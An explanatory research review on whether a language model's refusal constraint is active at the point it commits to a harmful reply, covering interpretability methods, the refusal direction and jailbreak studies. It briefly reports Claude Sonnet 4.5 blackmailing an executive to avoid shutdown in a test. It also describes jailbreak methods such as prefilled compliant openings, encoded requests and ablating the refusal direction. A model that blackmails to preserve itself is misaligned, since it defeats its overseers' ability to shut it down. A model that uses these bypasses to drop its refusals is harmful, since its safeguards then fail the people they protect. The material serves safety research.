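# Whether a language model's safety constraints are active when it commits to a harmful action

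## How a model chooses its next token, and what it means for a constraint to be active

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers train to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. This learned tendency to decline is a safety constraint. It usually holds, but users and researchers have found many jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a model to produce what it would normally refuse.

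A model writes its reply one token, or small piece of text, at a time, so in a harmful reply there is some point at which the harmful continuation became the likely one. The safety constraint may have been working against that continuation at that point but failed to prevent it. It may instead have acted only earlier, as the reply began, or only later, after the harmful text was written. These cases need different repairs, and telling them apart requires defining "at that point" and "active" precisely.

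### One generation step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and a few formatting symbols. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The values the model computes for a particular text are called activations. It computes them using weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every text.

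At every position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads it and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ in two parts:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

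The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on a single position. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the subscript $1:i$ limits attention to positions up to and including the current one.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the newest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling). The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. A generation step is one pass through the model, ending in the choice of one token.

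A reader sees one reply, but the model also assigns some probability to a vast number of others. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines harmful reachability as the total probability of all continuations within $L$ tokens that a judge would label harmful. The probability of a continuation is the product of its token probabilities. Two models can both refuse in the reply a tester happens to see and still differ widely in harmful reachability.

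### The chat template and refusal training

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one stretch of text, with a chat template marking who is speaking. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and the assistant header, a series of formatting tokens, then marks the start of the model's turn. Headers differ between models. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives a header for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B that names the assistant and then a channel, "final". A model chooses the first token of its reply from the activations at the last header token. Because the header follows the request, attention at the header tokens can draw on the whole request, and Arditi and colleagues searched there for the origin of refusals.

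Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to continue text in general. In fine-tuning on examples, they pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable. In preference optimisation, they adjust the weights to favour the better of two or more replies. Arditi and colleagues studied models of both kinds, including Qwen and Yi chat models trained on examples and Gemma and Llama models trained on preferences. Both methods change weights that the model uses at every generation step. The architecture has no component reserved for the constraint and no set step at which the constraint has to act.

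Training often fixes the wording of refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5 gave 91 refusals to a set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I".

### Sequence across tokens and sequence across layers

In such a system, "before" can mean either at an earlier token's generation step or in an earlier layer within the same step.

A model can work through several intermediate results in order before it chooses a single token. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports activity representing Texas on the way to that answer. When the researchers replaced it with activity representing California, the model wrote "Sacramento". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language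 Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At one position in the copied text, they could read "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers. The last few layers represented the next fragment of the sentence.

A constraint can therefore act during the same token step as a harmful choice, but in earlier layers. Early layers might detect the harm, middle layers might push towards declining, and the final layers might still select the harmful word. Some evidence suggests that refusal needs depth. Recurrent-depth models pass each token through the same layers several times, and *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that these models stop refusing when they make fewer passes.

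Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a later token cannot change activations already computed at earlier positions. If a sentence turns harmful only at its tenth word, the activations at the first nine stay the same. Later steps can still use those earlier activations, and sometimes depend on them heavily. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model already represented candidates for the line's last word, such as "rabbit", at the line break before it. Suppressing those candidates there and adding "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, several tokens later. The same change at other positions had no effect.

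A refusal signal could work like that planned rhyme. The model could compute it once, at the assistant header, and read it from there at every later step. A late step could therefore depend on the constraint even if the model did not assess the harm again at that step.

### Three senses of "active"

A constraint can be active in three senses, from weakest to strongest. It is readable if an observer can tell from the activations that the model has registered harm or is inclined to refuse. It is causally connected to the output if changing this activity changes the probabilities of the next tokens. It decides the output if removing this activity turns a refusal into compliance.

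A constraint can lower a harmful token's probability without changing which token is most likely. Suppose the model has only two possible tokens, one harmful and one that opens a refusal, and the harmful token's score is 4 points higher. Softmax then gives the harmful token a probability of 98%. A constraint that reduces the lead by 3 points lowers this to 73%, so it has a causal effect, but the harmful token is still more likely. Reducing the lead by 6 points would lower the probability to 12%, making the refusal token more likely.

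Experiments have found similar gaps. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the opening of its reply to commit it to the option it had ranked lower. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" was readable in its activations, far more strongly than when the opening committed it to the option it preferred. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the imposed option. The objection did not decide the outcome in those cases, and the reading alone doesn't show whether it had any influence.

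The same researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They removed activity associated with words like "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model had recognised a test. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had contributed to the model's restraint, but it was only part of the cause, because the model held back without it in the other 167 runs.

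### Tools that read activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that this does not show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the property may be present in a form too complex for the probe.

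Unlike a probe, which finds only what researchers already have labels for, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction, name it and treat it as a feature. The rebuilding is imperfect, and the names are interpretations. Features can also duplicate or absorb one another, and in a badly tuned autoencoder between 10% and 50% of the dictionary may almost never activate.

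Vocabulary lenses translate a middle layer's activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring matrix directly to those activations, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer, so it predicts the final output better but tends to miss the steps in between. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced and used for the readings above, scores each word by an activation's average effect on the model's present and later output. All three show single tokens, so readers can miss or misread a concept that takes several tokens to spell. Their reliability also varies by layer and by model. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In the smallest GPT-2 model, a forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found it worse than the logit lens at all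 11 layers tested.

### Tools that change activations

Causal claims need an intervention. Ablation removes something from the activations and looks for a change in behaviour. To remove a direction $\hat{r}$ from an activation $x$, for example, one subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

Arditi and colleagues used this operation to remove one "refusal direction", which suppressed refusal. If the model's behaviour changes after a removal, the model was relying on what was removed or on something removed along with it. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may have had another way to produce the same output.

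Steering adds a direction, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activations. If a behaviour follows, increasing the direction is enough to produce it. This doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, because adding a lot of the direction may work through side effects. A direction found on one kind of text may also fail on another.

In patching, researchers record activations while the model processes one text and insert them while it processes another. Patching one layer and position at a time shows where a difference between the two texts takes effect. The result depends on which texts they compare. A thorough search takes many runs.

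*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features a probe uses to detect truthfulness also influence a model's answers. The study broke down a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into autoencoder features, then ranked the features by their importance to the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. These figures do not carry over to refusal, because the study covered only truthfulness and single-word answers. But a probe that detects harm when a model makes a harmful choice may likewise be picking up activity that has little influence on that choice.

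Researchers use attribution graphs to trace the whole chain of steps leading to a particular token. They replace parts of the original model with a more interpretable model and map which features promote which others. The Texas step in the Dallas example came from such a graph. A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked theirs by intervention. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most methods of this kind also explain one token at a time. A harmful reply unfolds over many tokens, and Barez and colleagues list explaining such behaviour as an unsolved difficulty.

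### The commitment point

These tools don't show which step to examine. To find it, researchers use resampling. They cut a reply off at some position, let the model continue from there many times, and count how the continuations end. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied this method throughout whole replies by GPT-3.5, and also tried the likely alternatives to each token. In one reply to a trivia question, the correct name was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the predicted outcome shifted abruptly to a wrong one. In some cases, the outcome depended on a token as ordinary as a punctuation mark.

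The method can also be used to define the point at which a model commits to a harmful reply. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a continuation from the first $t$ tokens of the reply ends in the harmful outcome. The commitment point is the earliest position from which $p_t$ stays close to 1, say above 0.95, for the rest of the reply.

In an invented example, a user asks for an abusive letter to a neighbour, and the model writes one. A tester cuts the letter off at six places and samples 100 continuations from each.

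| Reply so far | Continuations that become abusive letters |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 6 of 100 |
| Dear | 31 of 100 |
| Dear Mr Hale, I | 28 of 100 |
| Dear Mr Hale, I have never | 64 of 100 |
| Dear Mr Hale, I have never met such a | 97 of 100 |
| Dear Mr Hale, I have never met such a mean | 99 of 100 |

Of the places tested, the commitment point is the word "a", which comes before any insult and well after the first word, where refusal was still the more likely outcome. The model chose "a" from the activations at the previous position, "such", so a tester would look for the constraint there, first reading the activations and then changing them to see whether the counts change.

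Comparing the probabilities of two fixed sentences, one complying and one refusing, takes less compute than sampling whole continuations, but it can be misleading. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* reports that Ouro-1.4B gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 89.5% of harmful prompts, although the replies it wrote showed a clear tendency to refuse. Inserting text by hand is another source of error. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on models' decisions compared with resampling, which uses only text that the model itself would produce.

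Resampling can miss rare harmless continuations, since even 100 harmful continuations out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 97%. A high count also shows only that the outcome was settled by the time the model reached that position, not that the latest words settled it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes this problem for sentences in a model's written reasoning. If the preceding text is constraining enough, the resampled sentence is often much like the original, so the comparison reveals little about what that sentence contributed.

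## What simultaneous and sequential activation predict about robustness

There are four main hypotheses about what the safety constraint was doing at the commitment point in a harmful reply.

Under the start-only gate, the constraint acts only at the start of the reply. Under the repeated check, the model applies the constraint at every generation step, or at regular points such as the ends of sentences. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to finish a sentence before they begin to refuse, which is some reason to consider checks at regular points. An outweighed constraint is active at the commitment point, but the pressure to continue the text is stronger. In late recognition, the model detects the harm only after it has begun to produce the harmful content.

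The repeated check and the outweighed constraint are both simultaneous accounts because the constraint is active when the model commits to the harmful action. Some of the four hypotheses can be true together. For example, a model could check at every step and have the constraint outweighed each time, or it could check at every step but detect no harm until the text becomes explicit.

### Competing objectives

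The idea of an outweighed constraint goes back to the first wave of ChatGPT jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced many of them to competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts bring these objectives into conflict.

In one of their examples, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training to follow instructions favours using the phrase, since developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so the model's pretraining on text then favours answering the request. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 22% with this instruction, 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting, and 3% with no jailbreak. Claude v1.3 refused every prompt in all three conditions, but combining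 several techniques produced harmful answers to more than 80% of the prompts with both models.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what training rewards. For example, InstructGPT's training objective penalises the model for moving too far from its original predictions while it is learning to be safe.

However, they could observe only the models' outputs, and training objectives can conflict without two signals competing at the commitment point. Safety training might instead act as a start-only gate, affecting just the first few words.

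Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the competition inside models. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a jailbreak succeeded more often when the researchers switched off some heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they called continuation heads. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the jailbreak's success rate on one set of prompts from 16% to 4%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%. This is good evidence of opposing influences on the same outcome. But the models wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, so these influences may compete only at the start of a reply.

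### Four tests

In the simplest test, researchers write the opening of a reply that agrees to a harmful request, called a prefill, and have the model continue it. From the same prefill, they can also restore the refusal signal (internal activity that pushes towards declining), block later tokens' attention to the opening, or read the activations with a monitor such as a probe. The hypotheses predict different results for these tests.

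| Hypothesis | Someone else fixes the opening | Testers restore the refusal signal mid-reply | Testers cut attention to the opening | A monitor reads the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-only gate | The model complies, and making the prefill longer changes little | Little effect once the opening has passed | The reply may lose its thread, but refusal does not return | The refusal signal appears at the opening, then fades |
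| Repeated check | Refusal returns at the next check | Works at any check, early or late | Little change, since each check can use the request itself | The refusal signal recurs throughout the reply |
| Outweighed constraint | Refusal becomes rarer as the prefill grows longer or more committed | Works if the signal is strong enough to overcome the pressure | Refusal returns as the pressure to continue falls | Harm and the refusal signal are both readable as the model commits |
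| Late recognition | An explicitly harmful prefill can bring refusal forward | Works even before the model has registered the harm | Little change, unless the opening contains the harm | Harm becomes readable only after the commitment point |

Kwon (2026, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*) ran versions of all four tests, mainly on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short, agreeable prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Adding a harm direction to the activations over the first half of the reply, including the prefill, brought refusals back to 42%. Adding it over the second half brought them to only 6%, even at double strength. A richer intervention, adding the average difference between refusing and complying runs, restored 74% when applied to the first half.

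Restoring the harm direction late in the reply had a weak effect, which fits a gate that acts only at the start. But restoring it only at the onset of the reply brought back just 9% of refusals, so the gate would have to span several tokens. Other results better fit a constraint that is active but outweighed. When Kwon used a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores. Cutting early attention to the full-strength prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while cutting the same amount of attention to other text left them at 1%. However, cutting attention to the prefill also reduced harmful output in a model without safety training.

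The monitor test was less informative about timing. Kwon's probe read the end of the request, before the prefill, and gave high harm scores whether or not the model went on to comply. This counts against late recognition, because it shows that the model had registered the harm before it committed to the action. It does not show whether the constraint was active when the model committed.

Monitors also need to distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) monitored a medical language model as it processed unsafe clinical requests. Signs of concern appeared while the model was reading the requests, including six that it went on to answer. Signs of refusal appeared mainly as it began to reply, and never appeared for those six. A monitor that detected only concern would have classified the constraint as active in every case.

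What a monitor detects also depends on where it reads. *ForeSight* (2026) trained a classifier on activations at the first generated token that still worked at later tokens, though less accurately in Qwen3-8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found harm much easier to read deep in a reply after inserting the assistant header again. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), models could tell harmful partial replies from harmless ones when a program asked them to at checkpoints. A weak reading at an ordinary token is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises harm only late, since it may be able to recognise the harm without showing it there. But being able to answer when asked doesn't show that the model runs such a check unprompted.

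*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to restoring the signal, in which researchers added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. When they added it in a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding it at every generation step brought refusals back. This suggests that refusal can depend on a signal sustained over many steps, but the repeated additions also delivered a much larger total dose, which could also explain the result.

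### Repeated checks can fail together

Repeated checks can be robust even if each one is weak, but less so when their results are correlated. In an invented example, each of 100 generation steps has an independent 2% chance of stopping a harmful reply, so about 13% of harmful replies ($0.98^{100}$) get past all the checks. If the checks are instead fully correlated, every later check repeats the result of the first, and 98% get through.

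Partial correlation between steps also greatly weakens the protection. Suppose that for half of the harmful requests, each step has a 4% chance of stopping the reply, and for the other half it has no chance. The average chance at the first step is still 2%, but about 51% of replies now get through all 100 tokens.

A language model's failures at different steps are likely to be correlated, because every step uses the same weights and much of the same text. Wei and colleagues described a second cause of jailbreaks, mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4, for instance, refused some requests in plain English but followed them when they were written in a text encoding. A model that fails to treat such a request as harmful at one step will probably fail at the next. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*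 (2025) similarly argues that combining safety techniques gives no more protection than using one if they all fail under the same conditions.

Even independent checks take time to work. If each token carries a 2% chance of stopping a harmful reply, about 82% of those replies get past the first 10 tokens, so the checks would rarely prevent harm that a model can do in 10 tokens. Trained self-correction can be slow too. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) took a model trained to recover from bad reasoning and prefilled the start of its reasoning. When the model showed self-reflection, the first sign came after the first quarter of the newly generated reasoning 69% of the time, and in the last quarter 12% of the time. That may be soon enough if the model corrects itself before it answers, but not if a user is reading the text as it appears.

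### An active constraint can still lose

As the earlier two-token example showed, a constraint can affect the output without deciding it. A further invented example keeps the constraint fixed and varies the pressure against it. The only options are refusing and continuing. Safety training adds 3 to the score for refusing, and the context adds 4 to the score for continuing. The probability of refusal is

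$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^4} \approx 0.27.$$

If the context adds 8 instead, the probability of refusal falls to about 0.007. The constraint is equally active in both cases, multiplying the odds of refusal by $e^3$, or about 20, so a monitor could give the same reading each time. Simultaneous activation is therefore not enough for robustness, which also depends on how strong the opposing pressure can become.

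Experiments support this kind of addition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered the model's activations towards or away from that persona. A simple formula closely fitted the log-odds of a matching answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative):

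$$\text{log-odds} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the model's initial leaning, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Steering against the persona increased the number of examples needed before the matching answer became the more likely one, but did not make the model immune to them. The formula's predictions of that number correlated with the observed values at 0.97. These were averages over one-word answers, so it is uncertain how well the formula would describe a long reply.

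Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived a more general limit. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one that starts with a small weight. Each sentence of a suitable prompt adds weight to the ill-behaved component, so a long enough prompt can make it dominate. For example, if the starting weight were one in a million and each sentence added 1 to the log-odds, about 14 sentences would be enough. The result assumes that the two components stay distinguishable and that training has weakened the bad behaviour without removing it.

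A constraint can also be present late in a reply but weak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models after standard preference training and 9.0 after training in stages. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with a constraint that acts only at the start of a reply, but whether either level of suppression is enough to prevent an unsafe reply depends on how strongly the model is being pushed toward one.

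### Whether an early decision can be enough

Simultaneous activation may not always be necessary either, because ordinary text prediction may be enough to complete a refusal once a model has begun one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. The model gave harmful replies to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 5% when the researchers began its reply with a few words of refusal. It had no trained constraint to apply at later steps, so the opening words must have caused most of this drop. Chat models may rely on the same effect, since the paper also found that safety training changes output probabilities mainly over the first few reply tokens, which it calls shallow safety alignment.

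An early decision might also persist in the activations, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied rhymes and factual recall in two small models. In the rhyming task, changing the planned word at the last token of the prompt could redirect the output, while the same change at earlier tokens had almost no effect. Attention heads carried the choice forward, and no later layer corrected it. But the output followed almost immediately, so this is better evidence of persistence across layers than across a long reply.

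*Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced the first token of a model's reasoning, kept the rest of the first 50 to 200 tokens fixed, and measured how much longer the reasoning continued. To test whether the effect of a refusal's opening persists, a similar experiment could swap the opening, keep the text after it fixed, and measure the chance of harmful output later in the reply. If that chance changed, later steps would still depend on the opening itself and not only on the text that followed it.

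Persistence can also work against safety. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, describe a general tendency of models to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on refusals, then inserted short harmful passages into its refusals at random positions. With 25-token passages, the model continued harmfully in 77% of cases, compared with 75% when the passage came at the start, so having already begun to refuse gave it no measurable protection. Training the model to recover from harmful openings reduced harmful continuations to 4% when the passage came at the start, but only to 18% when it came at a random position.

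A safety decision made at the start of a reply can be enough if the model reliably opens with a refusal and writes the rest of the reply itself. If other text can be inserted later, or the model can drift into harm after a harmless opening, a safeguard has to act at the point where the text becomes harmful.

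## Ordinary refusals: recognising harm and deciding to refuse before the first word

When a chat model refuses a plainly harmful request, it usually does so from the first word. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that writes no reasoning before its answer has to decide whether to refuse before it generates anything. Strictly, it only has to choose one token at that point, but refusals are worded so uniformly that the first token or two often determine the rest. Research on refusal has therefore concentrated on the steps in which the model processes the request and the assistant header.

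### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues began with a simple calculation. They gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens that follow the request, in every layer. For each position $i$ and layer $l$, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

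Here $D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the sets of harmful and harmless requests, and $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for request $t$. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the groups. The calculation gives one candidate direction for each position and layer. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another set of requests.

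They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they ablated the direction at every layer and every token, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. When they added it at a single layer, the models began to refuse requests from a set of 100 harmless ones. One direction was therefore necessary for most refusals and enough to produce them.

However, the effect of ablation depended on the rest of the prompt. The researchers also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights of Llama-2-7B. The edited model gave harmful answers to about 80% of a standard set of harmful requests, but to only 23% when its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was present. That prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful answers, so the model could presumably still refuse by following it.

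Later work found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation for 11 categories of request that models decline, from hate speech to questions with missing information. It compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, but it was close to 0 for several pairs.

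Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more detail. Removing directions revealed more differences between them. Without the safety direction, models made almost no safety refusals, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that they should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or asking for something the model can't do. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories suppressed refusals of every kind.

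Joad and colleagues explain this with features from a sparse autoencoder. Many features are active in most kinds of refusal, while others are specific to one topic or style, and adding any refusal direction shifts the shared ones. On this account, the refusal direction is a convenient way to control whether the model refuses, but it doesn't describe how the model comes to refuse.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

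The harmful requests in such experiments are also mostly the ones that the model refuses, so the direction calculated from the difference between the averages could reflect recognising harm, deciding to refuse, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished recognising harm from deciding to refuse. They had noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that normally follow the request, which suggested that part of the refusal process happens at those tokens. They therefore compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt, both of which can draw on the full request.

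The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request looked like other harmful requests and a refused harmless one looked like other harmless requests. At the last token of the prompt, activations grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions, but only the last token of the request tracked harmfulness in every model tested.

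Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for this grouping. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, and the model might misclassify the requests it handles wrongly. To test this, they steered the models with a harmfulness direction computed at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish their effects. The researchers then followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". An answer that identifies a request as harmful therefore begins with a word of agreement.

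| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering harmfulness | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answers as expected if it represents the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing that judgement.

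The second conclusion is less secure. When the request was harmful, the refusal direction made the model answer that the request could not cause harm, which is not really a refusal. A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised this ambiguity, and the researchers replied that the direction may mediate refusal shallowly, by eliciting particular tokens. If the direction favours "No" whatever the question, an unchanged "No" for a harmless request is weak evidence that the model's judgement also stayed the same.

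The distinction matters in practice because, as Zhao and colleagues found, some jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness representation remains strong. They built a detector from that representation in Qwen2, and it correctly classified 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the representation largely unchanged. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* similarly reports that when attacks suppressed the final refusal signal, a sparse pattern of activity upstream often persisted.

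Like any probe, however, such a detector may be picking up superficial features of the wording, as *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* points out. The steering results make this less likely for the harmfulness direction, because changing that direction reverses the model's answer about harm, and vocabulary alone would not explain the reversal. They do not show that every correct detection reflects the same judgement.

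### From particular dangers to a general refusal

Recognising some harms requires inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The model therefore has to combine the two ingredients before it chooses its first token. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal backwards from that token, the "I" of "I apologize", and ablated groups of features along the path to bypass it.

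They also estimated which features promote which others across prompts in general. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, promote features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, and these in turn promote refusal. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they fell loosely into several groups. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal has more structure than a single yes-or-no classifier.

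Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected this knowledge to the general features that trigger a refusal. Their evidence is that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. That evidence is suggestive at best, because pretraining text would have contained few examples of an assistant refusing anything.

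*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied this history more directly, using versions of OLMo-3-7B that its developer released from many stages of training. A set of three directions that separate moral from neutral text was almost in its final form by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated the set once, by about 40 degrees, and later training left it there. Fine-tuning seems to have built the refusal direction largely anew, however. When the calculation that gives the finished model's refusal direction was run on the pretrained model, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished one, about twice what chance would produce.

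To test how much the model's moral knowledge influences its refusals, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and patched activations from one request into the other, first along a single harm direction and then along progressively more of the moral directions. Adding directions kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what the harm direction alone could produce. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral directions. Ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but lowered the model's score on moral judgements only from 75% to 73%.

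Such a narrow input would help explain how a model can represent something as wrong and still help with it. But the patching result comes from OLMo-3. The same kind of patching suggested that refusal draws on broad moral content in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was inconclusive in Qwen2.5-7B.

In all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined, activations at the template token where the model decides how to reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary words, in the three models compared, they vary along more than 33. Moral content was readable at the ordinary words and the refusal direction at the template token, so attention has to carry whatever refusal needs from the words to the token. This fits the two positions that Zhao and colleagues found, recognition at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later.

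### Later layers can reverse a refusal

A similar order appears across layers. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some of the model's 32 layers for some tokens to save computation. They trained a probe at each layer to detect harmful requests from the last token of the prompt. By layer 16, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time.

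Recognition at that depth did not guarantee a refusal. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer. To find out whether later layers were responsible, Li and Harris made the model run or skip a single layer while processing the prompt. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote it when it skipped that layer. In another, running layer 20, which the model would otherwise have skipped, turned a harmful answer into a refusal. The probe at layer 16 had strongly identified both requests as harmful.

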